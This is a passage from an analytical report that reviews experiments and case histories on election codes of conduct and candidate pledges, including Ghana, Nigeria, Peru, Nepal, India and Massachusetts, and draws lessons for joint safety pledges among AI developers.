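To test punishment, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner had groups play ten rounds without it and then let members pay to fine one another. Everyone could see how much each numbered participant had put in. A fine cost the person imposing it between 5 and 20 cents and its target between 10 and 80 cents. Theory predicts that nobody will pay, because the whole group benefits from deterring a cheat but only one member pays the fee.

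People readily paid to fine each other. Without discussion, fines raised the yield from 21 to 37 per cent, but fees and fines left the group with 9 per cent, less than it had earned without punishment. Most fines hit the heaviest users, but some seem to have been what Ostrom calls "blind revenge", in which people who had been fined retaliated against the most restrained members, whom they suspected of fining them.

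When participants held one discussion before the fines began, the yield rose to 85 per cent, or 67 per cent after costs, compared with 55 per cent for a discussion without fines. An agreement gives people a shared standard of what deserves punishment, so they may need to punish less.

The best results came from groups that designed their own penalties. The experimenters recalled people who had already played and let each group decide whether to have fines and how large they should be. Four of the six groups adopted fines of between 10 cents and a dollar, and then broke their agreements only 4 per cent of the time. The two groups that didn't adopt a joint plan with fines reached 56 per cent of the maximum and defected 42 per cent of the time.

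The groups chose whether to adopt fines, and the willing ones may have been more cooperative to begin with. Six groups are too few to tell, so this result is weaker support than it looks for the common view among practitioners that parties keep the codes they write themselves. The same doubt applies to election codes such as Sierra Leone's.

Later studies differ on how much punishment adds to a promise. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, ran a similar game and found that letting people punish one another raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not they could also make agreements. Agreements without penalties did significantly better, and Cason and Gangadharan concluded that peer punishment was unnecessary. They suggested that earlier successes came from games with simpler payoffs, in which each contribution has the same cost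 and benefit however much others give.

Across many designs, though, punishment helps. *Reward, punishment, and cooperation* combined 187 estimates and found an average effect on cooperation of 0.70 for punishments and 0.51 for rewards, a difference that could be due to chance. Incentives worked better when they cost something to administer. Whether they came from a central authority or from the participants made no clear difference. This is encouraging for rivals with no regulator, but participants in these games are given a ready way to punish each other, which AI developers lack. A developer that catches a rival skipping tests can complain in public or start skipping tests too, and the second response harms everyone else as well.

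Ostrom also notes that people in these experiments scolded and fined defectors and then resumed cooperating, rather than using grim triggers. The permanent retaliation in the simplest models therefore poorly describes how groups sustain agreements.

### Observers at Ghana's registration centres

Field experiments with political parties avoid some of these weaknesses, because the parties are real organisations competing for national power. In Ghana, which has two main parties and close presidential elections, researchers have twice sent observers to randomly chosen places. These experiments measured the effect of the observers, not of a pledge, because any code the parties had signed applied in observed and unobserved places alike.

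In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln (2012) studied the 13 days of voter registration before the 2008 elections. A party that plans to stuff ballot boxes has a reason to pad the register first, because a polling station with more votes than registered voters attracts attention. The Electoral Commission expected 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million. Some of the excess came from people who had lost their cards and registered again by mistake, but the parties also accused each other of driving in supporters to register illegally.

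The researchers worked with CODEO, a coalition of Ghanaian civic groups, in four of the country's ten regions. They sorted constituencies into groups of three with similar past results and randomly chose one from each group to receive observers, which gave 13 constituencies with observers and 26 without. Within the 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas, the local units that make up a constituency. Observers visited only those areas, unannounced, for an hour or two at first and for up to a day on later visits.

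This two-stage draw allowed the researchers to look for misconduct that had moved. If they had compared only observed and unobserved areas in the same constituency, a party that drove its supporters to the next village would have made the observers look more effective than they were, or hidden a wider deterrent effect. They found three things:

- In constituencies with observers, the number of registered voters grew by 4.1 percentage points less than elsewhere, even in areas that no observer visited. The average growth since 2004 was about 26 per cent.
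- In the areas assigned an observer, growth was lower by a further 3.5 points.
- Each observer assigned within 5 kilometres raised an area's growth by about 2.7 points.

The last result is the evidence of displacement. The effect was strongest at short distances, as you would expect if party agents were taking people by van or bus to the nearest unwatched centre. When Ichino and Schündeln left nearby observers out of the calculation, they found no detectable effect of observers.

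Changes in registration are an indirect measure, since observers might also have affected honest voters or made officials stricter. To check whether officials had become stricter, the researchers surveyed them afterwards. About 60 per cent of those who said an observer had come reported asking people for identification, compared with 56 per cent of those who said none had. Greater strictness also would not easily explain why registration rose in neighbouring areas.

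The observers reduced registration by an estimated net 4,600 people in the 13 constituencies. If the effect were the same across the whole country, the reduction would be about 87,000 people, more than the winning margin of under 50,000 votes in that year's presidential run-off. But the net reduction depends on the constituency-wide fall, the least certain of the three estimates. Without that fall, the increases near observed areas would have outweighed the decreases within them.

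### Fraud and violence on polling day

Asunka, Brierley and colleagues (2016), in *Electoral Fraud or Violence*, studied polling day in 2012, when each observer stayed at one station from opening until the public count. They sampled 2,310 polling stations in 60 constituencies. They randomly assigned each constituency to have observers at 30, 50 or 80 per cent of its sampled stations, then randomly chose which stations to observe. If parties move their misconduct away from observers, unobserved stations should differ between constituencies with many observers and those with few.

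They used turnout as the main sign of fraud. High turnout can be genuine, but it shouldn't depend on whether a station was randomly assigned an observer. At about 4 per cent of stations, turnout exceeded 100 per cent. For violence and intimidation, they relied on reports from observers, officials and party representatives at the stations.

Observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. In constituencies that one party dominated, fraud may have moved to unobserved stations, though Asunka and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. In competitive constituencies, fraud did not move, but there was strong evidence that violence did.

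Their explanation is that moving fraud elsewhere takes organisation. Activists need friendly officials and neighbours who will keep quiet, and a dominant party has these almost everywhere in its territory. In a competitive area the other side is watching too, so a party has fewer places to cheat. Intimidation needs much less help, and in a close contest it can keep the opponent's voters at home. A monitor who looks only for fraud might therefore report success where the party has turned to violence.

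*Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, from EGAP, a network of researchers who run experiments on governance, reports that even in districts with many observers, overvoting at unobserved stations rose by an average of only 13 per cent. Observers therefore reduced fraud overall. In competitive districts they deterred it even at stations they didn't visit, but in the two parties' strongholds a very large amount of fraud moved to unobserved stations.

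The general lesson applies to AI developers, but the percentages don't. A lab is like a party stronghold because its own staff control the premises and outsiders see little. If evaluators examine only the models a lab is about to release, the lab could take more risks with models it uses internally. If they measure hours of testing, it could run many easy tests. Embedded evaluators would see more of a lab's work, but they would still need to look for changes in what the lab does outside their view. If only some labs have embedded evaluators, the others gain an advantage, which is worse than one party moving its own misconduct elsewhere.

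### Exposure as a sanction

The observers in Ghana had no power to stop anyone. False registration carries up to a year in prison, but Ichino and Schündeln note that the authorities almost never prosecute it. In 2008 CODEO issued only two general press statements about registration, one during the exercise and one at the end. Party agents still changed their behavior, so it seems that monitors can deter some misconduct without a large or certain penalty.

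Asunka and colleagues offer several reasons why observers might deter cheating. Activists may fear legal trouble or disgrace among neighbours, or they may simply dislike cheating in front of a stranger. An observer also makes it harder to recruit a polling official who could lose future government work. The experiments don't separate these motives, which would apply to companies to different degrees. An engineer may be as reluctant to cheat in front of an evaluator as a party activist is in front of an observer, but only if the evaluator can recognise the cheating. Cheating in a training run is much harder to see than a stuffed ballot box.

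National reputation is a different sanction because it works only if voters desert a party they otherwise support. Asunka and colleagues assume that this sometimes happens, so a dominant party that uses violence in its own territory risks alienating its supporters. The absence of any sign that violence moved within strongholds fits this assumption, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a party gains nothing by frightening away people who were going to vote for it. The result is therefore little evidence of whether supporters would punish their own party for breaking a pledge that had helped it win.

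Some evidence suggests that public campaigns can change behaviour without observers. Asunka and colleagues cite an experiment by Collier and Vicente in Nigeria, in which a campaign against electoral violence reduced violence and increased turnout. Such a campaign is more like a pledge than sending observers is, since it works by changing what people expect and tolerate, but the parties didn't have to promise anything.

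Researchers could test pledges directly by inviting candidates in randomly chosen districts to sign one and comparing their conduct with that of candidates elsewhere, including in neighbouring districts where the same parties might make up for their restraint. Elections offer hundreds of districts for such a trial. Researchers can't do the same with five AI developers that all compete in one market, because any company left out of the pledge would change the result for the rest.

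## Case histories: codes meant to keep elections peaceful and fair

Until someone runs such a trial, most evidence on party pledges comes from individual elections, and much of it from people who helped arrange the pledges. Kayitare and colleagues collect nine case histories in their guide for people who run negotiations over codes. The guide's publishers, International IDEA and the Swiss foreign ministry, support such negotiations. Sébastien Brack, who wrote the chapter on Nigeria, is an adviser at the Kofi Annan Foundation, which helped broker the agreement there. These authors know how the parties reached their agreements, but they have an interest in the agreements looking successful.

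### Ghana's party codes, 2000 to 2012

Ghana has held regular multiparty elections since 1992, and party supporters have often snatched ballot boxes or attacked opponents during them. The parties had their first code in 2000 and adopted new ones for the elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. According to Ransford Gyampo, who wrote the chapter on Ghana in Kayitare and colleagues, officials of rival parties hardly spoke to each other before 2003, because anyone seen doing so came under suspicion. That year the Institute of Economic Affairs, a research institute in Accra, began holding monthly meetings for the leaders of the parties in parliament. It also gave the parties some funding, which was another reason for them to keep coming.

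The codes of 2008 and 2012 grew out of these meetings. A consultant approved by the party leaders drafted the 2012 code, and the leaders settled the text at a weekend retreat. They finished at least a year before the vote.

The first code asked parties, among other things, to protect the integrity of the election and cooperate with its officials. The 2012 code was more specific on some points. It required parties to discourage their members from voting more than once, and it spelled out what counts as an abuse of incumbency (using public office to help a campaign).

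Monitoring became more elaborate in 2008. Each of Ghana's ten regions had an enforcement body made up of the parliamentary parties and the regional directors of the Electoral Commission and the National Commission for Civic Education. These bodies investigated breaches and reported them to a National Enforcement Body in Accra. As sanctions, other party leaders could rebuke offenders and the national body could name them publicly. The national body could also alert the security services to a threat, but it could not fine or disqualify anyone.

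Two small parties without seats in parliament boycotted the launch of the 2008 code because the institute had excluded them from its events with presidential candidates, MyJoyOnline reported. One of them said it would abide by the code anyway. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a forecasting company, raised a more serious worry. It warned that an enforcement body that failed to act on blatant breaches could backfire and help undermine the election's legitimacy, Modern Ghana reported.

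Assessments of the 2008 code differed on whether it worked. In *The 2008 Political Parties’ Code of Conduct in Ghana*, a study published that November, Gyampo concluded that the enforcement bodies had made no practical difference and called the code a toothless bulldog. The following January, Fred Deegbe, chairman of the national enforcement body, said the election had seen the lowest number of violent incidents and gave most of the credit to the parties' adherence to the code, according to Ghana Business News' *Two bodies say election 2008 recorded less breaches of law* (2009).

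Neither verdict is conclusive. Gyampo's study came out before polling day in December, so it couldn't cover the vote or the count. Deegbe was judging the work of the body he led. The observer experiment during voter registration that year suggests that party agents were still padding the register where no observers were present. An election report excerpted in ACE Project's *Recommendation 1 (Legal Framework) Ghana 2008* recommended that the code become legally binding and that the Electoral Commission penalise parties that broke it.

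Gyampo had a higher opinion of the 2012 code, writing in 2017 that it had played a key role in keeping the peace, although parties could still ignore parts of it. The difference may reflect changed conditions rather than a change of mind. By 2012 party leaders had been meeting every month for nine years, and it is harder to ignore a rebuke from people one will see again next month. Even so, researchers who watched polling stations that year found signs of both fraud and violence.

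### Ghana's vigilante groups and the 2024 election

Vigilante groups linked to Ghana's two main parties, the New Patriotic Party (NPP) and the National Democratic Congress (NDC), commit much of the country's election violence. On 31 January 2019, violence broke out at a polling station during a by-election in Accra. The National Peace Council, a state body that promotes peaceful elections, then held talks with the parties, and a technical committee wrote a 31-page code and roadmap for getting rid of the groups. Ghana also passed a law against vigilantism that year.

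The NDC, then in opposition, had proposed the council as mediator. But when the governing NPP signed the code on 4 February 2020, the NDC declined. Graphic Online's *NDC signs peace document* reports that the party's representative said he wasn't qualified to sign and that the text could be better. According to Citi Newsroom, the NDC also argued that it couldn't effectively monitor an agreement that others with a part to play hadn't signed.

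The NDC did sign later that year. Its chairman then complained that the parties could carry out only four of the document's 22 main tasks, and that the other 18 were up to the government. He added that the government had taken no action against people whom an official inquiry had found responsible for violence.

This argument was convenient for a party that didn't want to sign, but it was also reasonable. A party that disbands its vigilantes is worse off if the police let the other side's vigilantes continue. It needs to know that the state will act, and a rival party can't promise that unless it controls the government. The opposition was therefore asking the NPP for more than it could itself offer in return.

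On 3 August 2020 the council set up a ten-member monitoring committee, drawn largely from religious, civic and state bodies, Citi Newsroom reported. In early December the two main presidential candidates signed a separate peace pact, following pacts in 2012 and 2016. Ghana News Agency (2020) reported that President Akufo-Addo promised to accept the people's verdict and that his NDC opponent, John Mahama, promised peace before, during and after the vote. Violence connected with that election killed at least eight people.

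The parties tried again in July 2024 with a code the council had designed on vigilantism and election violence. Representatives of both main parties conceded that their youth wings had sometimes used violence and intimidation, according to the Kofi Annan Foundation's *Ghana's general elections*. This time the monitors included the parties, the police and the Electoral Commission, and were to report breaches to the parties and the council, which would mediate.

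That September the NDC refused to sign a new presidential peace pact. DW's *Ghana 2024 election* (2024) reports that the party's chairman said earlier pacts had achieved nothing, and that the party demanded justice for those who had died in 2020. The NDC also wanted the head of the police to sign. Albert Arhin was the coordinator of CODEO, the coalition that had supplied observers for the experiments. He thought the NDC might have a point about the unpunished deaths, but he objected that its refusal implied its own people might also commit violence because nobody gets punished.

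*Election 2024* (Arthur-Mensah, 2024) reported that in the end all 12 candidates signed or sent a representative to the ceremony on 28 November, nine days before the vote. Mahama said at the ceremony that the pact would work only if people backed it with substantive action.

*Electoral Violence Cases Recorded on the 2024 Elections* (2024), a joint statement by the Ghanaian research centre CDD-Ghana and its partners, reports 76 violent incidents. This figure is the sum of 24 attacks on public facilities, six deaths and 46 injured people, so it isn't a count of separate events. Police had arrested 132 suspects by 18 December.

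The accompanying list of incidents describes who did what. In October, supporters of the two parties clashed in Accra over the routes of their campaign walks, injuring nine people. But only five of the roughly 30 incidents listed for the Greater Accra, Central and Eastern regions happened before polling day. Many of the rest happened at collation centres, where officials add up the results from polling stations.

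In one Accra constituency, alleged NDC supporters broke down the doors of the centre, threatened officials and tore up the result sheets. Elsewhere, attackers set fire to two offices of the Electoral Commission. The commission declared Mahama the winner on 9 December with results from only 267 of 276 constituencies, because party supporters had besieged its offices in the other nine, according to JURIST's *Ghana dispatch* (2024).

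The losing candidate, Mahamudu Bawumia of the NPP, had conceded on 8 December, the day before the official declaration. He did so to ease tensions, according to International IDEA's *General election, 7 December 2024*. He therefore kept the part of the pledge that a candidate could keep in person, even though he had lost. Some supporters broke the promise of peaceful conduct, and many of the suspected offenders were from the winning side.

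CDD-Ghana and its partners conclude that neither the 2019 law nor the Peace Council's roadmap had any positive effect on election violence. Commonwealth observers, by contrast, found the election transparent, credible and peaceful, according to The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth report on Ghana’s 2024 elections highlights orderly process* (2025). The two verdicts differ partly in scope, since observers assess a whole election and CDD-Ghana was documenting its worst moments. Deaths fell from at least eight to six, but that difference is far too small to credit to a code. It is equally hard to prove that the code did nothing, because nobody knows how many people would have died without it.

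The clearest failure was in punishing offenders. CDD-Ghana and its partners report that the authorities have successfully prosecuted only a few cases over the years. IWPR reported that, within days of taking office, Mahama ordered investigations into the violence of 2020 and 2024.

### Nigeria's peace accords

Nigeria's 2015 election looked more dangerous than any of Ghana's. Muhammadu Buhari, the main opposition candidate, had lost in 2003, 2007 and 2011, and more than 800 people had died in protests after his 2011 defeat. He believed he had lost each time because of fraud, and declared that he wouldn't accept another loss. Militants from President Goodluck Jonathan's ethnic group threatened to resume an insurgency in the oil-producing Niger Delta if he lost.

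Brack writes that Jonathan's adviser on inter-party relations did most of the work on the text that became the Abuja Accord. Buhari at first saw it as a ploy to make him concede a fourth time. Kofi Annan, the former UN secretary-general, persuaded him in a late-night hotel meeting by arguing that the accord would constrain Jonathan as much as Buhari. Buhari apparently found this argument, which is the basic logic of a joint pledge, more convincing than an appeal to peace.

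The candidates promised to campaign on issues and not on religion or ethnicity, to avoid inciting violence and to speak out against it. They also promised to take "proactive measures" to prevent violence, a phrase vague enough to cover almost any action. The most specific commitment was to accept the results the election commission declared.

The candidates were to monitor the accord themselves. Nigerian elder statesmen and religious leaders had also formed what became the National Peace Committee. The accord set no formal penalty for violations, but the candidates signed it on live television in front of their party leaders and the ambassadors of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The organisers wanted activists in the field to see that their leaders wouldn't condone violence this time.

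The two main candidates renewed the pledge just before the vote. On polling day, Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group that had not signed the pledge, killed 41 people at voting centres. According to Brack, violence by the parties' supporters stayed limited. Buhari won and Jonathan conceded. It was the first time a sitting Nigerian president had lost an election.

How much of this was due to the accord? Only Jonathan's promise was tested, because he lost and had armed sympathisers who had threatened to fight. The killings of 2011 followed Buhari's defeat, but in 2015 he won, so his supporters had no reason to riot.

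But other pressures pushed Jonathan towards conceding. His party had split, and a former president from its own ranks was attacking him in the press. Several opposition parties had united behind Buhari. Brack adds that most people accepted the election commission's results despite local fraud because its leaders were so widely respected, and that Jonathan seems to have realised quickly that he no longer had wide support.

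The credible count probably mattered more than the signed accord. A loser who can plausibly say that the official result is false can break a promise to accept it without much shame. Buhari had said this about his defeats for years, but Jonathan couldn't plausibly say it in 2015. The accord may still have helped, because it had set out publicly, in advance, what an honourable loser would do, and foreign governments had watched him agree to it. But all these pressures favoured conceding, and one election can't show how much each contributed.

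Nigerian candidates signed further accords before the 2019 and 2023 elections. On 18 August 2026, the day before campaigning began for the 2027 election, candidates signed another, pledging to campaign peacefully and on issues. Their pledge therefore covers the whole campaign, whereas Ghana's 2024 pact covered only the last nine days. The Peace Committee also arranges accords for state elections. On 30 July 2026, 14 parties signed one before the vote for governor of Osun state, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026).

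The candidates disagreed about how to enforce the national accord. Eboesomi (2026), in *Tinubu, Obi, Sowore, others sign peace accord ahead of 2027 campaigns*, reported that Peter Obi asked voters to reject politicians who broke it, while Omoyele Sowore dismissed it as a "ritual" and called for sanctions. According to Wahab (2026), in *2027*, the organisers say the accord rests on the constitution, the Electoral Act and the election commission's guidelines. Those rules bind the parties whether or not they sign, so the accord adds no penalty of its own. Itua (2026), in *Signed, sealed, ignored*, argues that candidates have broken such accords more often than they have kept them, and blames the lack of legal consequences.

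The 2015 accord had no legal consequences either, so if later accords did worse, the lack of consequences can't be the only reason. Another may be who attended. Brack's advice from 2015 was that the main rivals must sign in person, not just their representatives or party leaders. In 2026 President Bola Tinubu sent the Secretary to the Government in his place, according to the official text of his speech, *Remarks by President Bola Ahmed Tinubu* (2026).

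### Peru's honour tribunal

Peru's Electoral Ethics Pact is aimed more at dishonest campaigning than at violence. After an authoritarian government fell in 2000, few Peruvians trusted the parties that competed in elections. A civic group, Transparencia, invited the parties to negotiate a code for the 2001 election. In 2005 the National Electoral Jury, the country's top election authority, took up the idea with help from Transparencia, International IDEA and others, and 20 parties signed the resulting pact. The parties have negotiated a new version for later national and local elections.

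Percy Medina Masías writes in Kayitare and colleagues that talks on the pact begin a year before parties start to nominate candidates, so that the campaign doesn't spoil them. The jury presents a draft and the parties debate it, usually reaching agreement but occasionally putting it to a vote. The 2005 pact covered advertising, state neutrality and public order. Parties also promised to publish their candidates' personal backgrounds and details of their programmes.

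A Tribunal of Honour monitors compliance. The parties choose its five unpaid members and two alternates by consensus. A secretary follows the press for the members, who can take up a case on their own initiative or after a complaint. Their only sanction is public criticism, either a general appeal for better behaviour or a warning that condemns a particular act.

In the tribunal's best-known case, from the 2016 election, journalists reported that a presidential candidate had plagiarised parts of a doctoral thesis. The tribunal heard the candidate in private and declared that the plagiarism broke the pact and made the candidate "unsuitable for public office". Because the press and public were pressing it to punish a candidate's past misconduct, the tribunal later had to explain that it judged only unethical conduct.

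This was a harsh statement for a body that the parties had picked themselves. But journalists had found the offence, so the tribunal only added authority to a scandal that voters already knew about. The offence was also plagiarism in a thesis years earlier, not a campaign promise broken while rivals kept theirs, so the case provides little evidence about whether the pact restrains competition.

The promise to publish candidates' backgrounds provides better evidence, because anyone can see whether a party has kept it. Congress later made publication a legal duty, and Medina Masías calls the first pact a success and says it prepared the way for this law. The parties may have kept the promise mainly because they gave up little by doing so, but once the law required publication, a party that published its candidates' embarrassing records no longer had to worry that a rival would hide its own.

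### Codes written by election commissions: Nepal and India

In Nepal the election commission writes the code, and it did so very differently in two elections. The first was in 2008, soon after a civil war, when Nepalis elected an assembly to draft a new constitution. Since the commission couldn't consult all 75 registered parties every day, it worked on the text with the 13 in the interim parliament. Party representatives signed the minutes of each point they agreed on. The code was legally binding, and the commission could fine offenders, bar candidates for six years or annul a victory.

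Bhojraj Pokharel, who headed the commission at the time, writes in Kayitare and colleagues that the parties mostly respected the code. Yet attackers killed, injured or kidnapped many people, including candidates, during the process. The commission postponed or cancelled voting at 106 polling stations, partly because of violence. Mediators had to step in whenever a political killing or a major breach threatened the election. In the end all the parties accepted the results.

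Before the 2022 local elections, the commission issued a stricter code without properly consulting the parties. Pradhan's *Election Commission has stricter code of conduct* reports that on 5 April the main opposition party, the CPN-UML, and several fringe parties refused to sign a commitment to follow it. Two days later, UML leaders submitted objections to at least six provisions. The code still took effect on 8 April.

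The code's rules were specific. Candidates could display one party flag and one flag with the party's election symbol at each campaign office, but could not use either flag anywhere else. Citizens could not endorse candidates on social media. A general secretary of the Nepali Congress, another of the main parties, called this rule unconstitutional and said he was "not obliged to follow it".

One party broke the code on 9 April, the day after it took effect, by using flags and children in a rally, and another did the same on 10 April. The first party did not receive a warning letter until 29 April. Politicians and officials went on inaugurating projects and laying foundation stones, and teachers joined campaigns, although the code forbade all of this. By the time of Pradhan's report, the commission had sent warning letters and seized a shipment of flags from a UML activist, but had fined nobody.

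The parties that received warnings weren't the ones Pradhan names as refusing to sign, so the refusal is weaker support than it seems for the view that parties must help to write a code. The code was imposed on the parties, it was impractical, and the commission didn't have the staff to check it. Real consultation might have fixed the first two faults by removing the rules that nobody could follow, but it wouldn't have provided the staff. The far wider consultation of 2008 also didn't prevent killings.

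India's Model Code began as an agreement among parties in Kerala in 1960. The Election Commission later adopted it, but began to enforce it seriously only in the 1990s. In 1996 the commission sent camera crews to rallies to gather its own evidence, so it no longer had to rely on accusations from rivals.

India's ban on laying foundation stones once the commission has announced an election is clear, because the act is public and the date is known. Nepal's code of 2022 had almost the same rule, and officials broke it openly. Specific wording makes a breach easy to recognise, but it doesn't deter people who expect no penalty beyond a letter.

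### Public exposure or a quiet word

Kayitare and colleagues regard damage to a party's reputation as the strongest penalty a voluntary code has. They think exposure can deter better than formal penalties where courts are slow and the state is bad at investigating. They concede that some parties don't much care whether they look ethical.

Exposing a breach requires establishing what happened. Kayitare and colleagues recommend using people who are already watching, such as party agents, election observers, officials in the field and journalists. They note that a system that relies on complaints from rivals tends to favour richer parties, which can gather more evidence. They also warn that parties may use accusations to attack rivals during the campaign, and that repeated accusations can reduce public trust in the whole election.

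Many practitioners therefore prefer to deal with breaches in private. In Tunisia in 2014, the parties that had signed a charter met every two weeks during the campaign. Their follow-up committee had the authority to denounce offenders but never did, because the parties settled even highly inflammatory disputes among themselves. In Myanmar in 2015, the parties' monitoring committee went further and issued joint statements against tearing down posters or using religion in politics, but it did not name anyone who had done so.

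A private approach suits breaches that party leaders didn't order. It gives them a chance to discipline their supporters before the other side retaliates, which is the recommended response under the theory when nobody can tell a deliberate defection from a local mistake. But if only the parties learn of a breach, voters can't punish it, and the party avoids the damage to its reputation that the guide relies on. Private correction then works only while each party still wants the others to hold back. Both cases also come from the first elections of a new political order, when the parties shared an interest in the vote taking place at all.

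### How the pledges broke

| Code | Who wrote it | Monitor | Sanction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana 2008 | Parties, convened by a research institute | National and regional enforcement bodies | Public naming | Signs of a padded register; the enforcement body reported little violence |
| Ghana 2024 | Peace Council, after talks with parties | Parties, police, officials and civic groups | None of its own; mediation | Six deaths and attacks on collation centres; the loser conceded |
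| Nigeria 2015 | President's adviser, with outside mediators | The candidates | None | Limited party violence; the losing president conceded |
| Peru since 2005 | Parties, from the election authority's draft | Tribunal of Honour | Public criticism | One promise became law; the tribunal condemned a candidate in 2016 |
| Nepal 2008 | Commission with 13 parties | Commission | Fines, bans, annulled victories | Killings and kidnappings; all parties accepted the results |
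| Nepal 2022 | Commission | Commission | Warning letters in practice | Open breaches from the first days |
| India since 1960 | Parties, later the commission | Commission | No penalty in statute | General compliance in 1962, by the commission's account |

In both Ghana and Nigeria, national leaders kept their pledges better than local party members did. Leaders may lack control over activists hundreds of kilometres away, or may find it useful to sign a pledge and let others break it. International IDEA reports that Ghana's parties incited supporters to gather in large numbers at collation centres in 2024, which is hard to blame on a few unruly individuals. In one constituency, a parliamentary candidate threatened bloodshed if the other party's supporters intimidated his own side. A party that disciplines such people shows that it meant its promise, so a code could usefully require parties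 to report what action they took.

Local people also had their own reasons to fight. Bawumia's concession settled Ghana's presidential race, which was the one the candidates had signed a pact about, but their supporters were still fighting in dozens of parliamentary races. Several of the crowds at collation centres were angry about those.

The timing fits the theory's prediction that defection increases as a known end approaches. Once voting is over, voters can no longer punish a party for violence, but tearing up a result sheet may still change who wins. CDD-Ghana's list probably exaggerates the pattern, though, because four people monitored violence before polling day and another 20 tracked incidents on the day itself. Violence is also one of the most visible ways to break a pledge, so detecting violations quickly evidently doesn't help much if nobody acts on them.

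A breach that goes unpunished makes the next pledge harder to agree on. The NDC gave this as its reason for refusing to sign Ghana's 2024 pact. In Georgia in 2016, the main opposition party stayed out of talks on a code because the authorities had not punished the people behind an attack in the village of Kortskheli. AI developers could face the same problem if they are asked to renew a pledge that a rival has broken without consequences.

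Groups outside a code can also undo some of its effect. In Myanmar, 89 of the 90 registered parties signed, but powerful political groups that weren't parties continued their verbal attacks. The signatories had no way to restrain these groups, whose attacks could still help whichever party they favoured.

People in Ghana and Nigeria have proposed stronger penalties, but a monitor must also be willing to use them against a party that may soon be in power. Pokharel writes that in Nepal in 2008, police and election officials worried that enforcing the rules would hurt their own prospects as the opposition gained influence. Kenya's code for the 2013 election was part of the law, but some people there still thought the election commission was too lenient with the main parties.

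## Case histories: pledges about money, online campaigning and coalition partners

Most codes against election violence leave the penalty undecided until after a breach, when somebody has to be willing to impose it. Early in 2012 Scott Brown, the Republican US senator from Massachusetts, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, signed a pledge that set the penalty in advance.

### The People's Pledge in Massachusetts, 2012

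The pledge was about advertising by outside groups, which spend money on an election independently of the candidates. The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United* let these groups raise unlimited sums. They spent $1.3 billion on the federal elections of 2012, more than five times as much as in 2008 or 2010, according to Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on money in politics. Congress could do little about this spending after the ruling, but candidates could still make a deal with each other.

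Brown and Warren couldn't order outside groups to stay away, so they made the groups' help expensive. The "People's Pledge" worked like this:

1. An outside group paid for a television, radio or online advertisement that praised one candidate or attacked the other.
2. The candidate whom the advertisement helped owed half of what it had cost.
3. That candidate paid the money, out of campaign funds, to a charity of the opponent's choice.

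If a group spent $100,000 attacking Warren, Brown's campaign would lose $50,000 that it could have spent on its own advertisements. The group's spending would help Brown only if it did more for him than his own staff could have done with that $50,000. A clumsy or off-message advertisement could leave him worse off than no advertisement.

These groups, unlike outsiders, wanted one of the signatories to win, so a penalty on that signatory could deter them even though they had promised nothing. It would not deter a group that disliked both candidates, and a hostile group could even run an advertisement "for" a candidate to trigger the fine.

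Few people expected the pledge to last. ABC News' *Scott Brown's Anti-Third Party Pact Written By Third Party* (2012) called it "already unraveling" within weeks, because the file Brown's campaign sent to reporters had come from the top lawyer of the National Republican Senatorial Committee. The committee, which works to elect Republican senators, was one of the groups the pledge was supposed to keep out. The link was embarrassing but may have helped the pledge, since at least one important group knew the terms from the start.

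Two groups tested the pact several months before the election with advertisements on Brown's behalf. Brown paid Warren's charities both times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Mass. Senate race*. The payments, half the cost of each advertisement, were small for a Senate campaign, but they gave every other group reason to expect that Brown would pay again. A later Boston.com report, *Surprise*, described the pact as surviving "to the amazement of partisans". Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) judged the pact almost entirely successful in keeping outside money out of the race.

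The figures behind that verdict come from *A Plea for a Pledge*, a Common Cause report that compared the Massachusetts race with three other competitive Senate races of 2012 (Miller, 2013, *Group's study backs pact that limited outside political spending*). The report found less outside spending and fewer negative advertisements in Massachusetts than in the other states. The Valley Advocate reported that outside spending made up only 9 per cent of the total in Massachusetts.

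Common Cause was urging other candidates to sign the same pledge, and three races are a small comparison group. The pledge may also have moved spending elsewhere, just as the presence of observers in Ghana moved some misconduct to places nearby. A national group that stayed out of Massachusetts could spend its money on a close race in another state. If some of that money went to the three comparison states, the gap between them and Massachusetts exaggerates how much spending the pledge prevented. But Brown and Warren had promised only to keep the money out of their own race, and they largely did.

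### Why later candidates declined it

The next pair of candidates to sign the pledge were Ed Markey and Stephen Lynch, rivals for the Democratic nomination in a 2013 special Senate election in Massachusetts. They closed one gap by extending the pledge to direct mail. It still didn't cover automated phone calls, according to Common Cause's *Citizens United Snubbed by Renewed Peoples Pledge*.

Markey won the nomination and asked the Republican candidate, Gabriel Gomez, to sign the pledge for the general election, but Gomez declined. GBH (2013), a Boston broadcaster, observed that Brown might have lost re-election the year before because of the pledge. Gomez was also new to the contest, and his campaign told reporters it had raised $100,000 in the days since he won the nomination, according to WBUR (2013). A candidate who starts with less money than the opponent gives up more by refusing outside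 help. Outside groups returned to Massachusetts and paid for a wave of negative advertisements.

Brown's own change of mind is the most telling case. In February 2014 he told students at Cornell University how successful the pledge had been. HuffPost's *Scott Brown Touted His 'People's Pledge'* reported that he opposed signing one in New Hampshire the next month, as he prepared to run for the Senate there. Brown had thought of the pledge, paid a penalty under it and seen it work, so he can't have refused because he doubted its effectiveness. He probably refused because he expected outside groups to help him more than his opponent. In prisoner's dilemma terms, he no longer preferred mutual restraint to a fight in which neither side held back.

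Candidates proposed the pledge in several other races that year, including Senate contests in Alaska and Kentucky, and the candidates in Rhode Island's Democratic primary for governor signed one. But WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) found that the demand was as often a way to needle an opponent as an attempt to limit outside money. A candidate who expects little outside help risks nothing by proposing a pledge. The candidate gains if the opponent signs, and can attack the opponent for refusing. The number of proposals, which Public Citizen says rose dramatically in 2014, is therefore a poor measure of how many candidates wanted the pledge to take effect.

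### The Dutch code on online advertising, 2021

Brown and Warren could rely on journalists and each other to notice a television advertisement. Online, a party can show different messages to different groups of voters, and its rivals may see none of them. Choosing small audiences by their personal data is called microtargeting.

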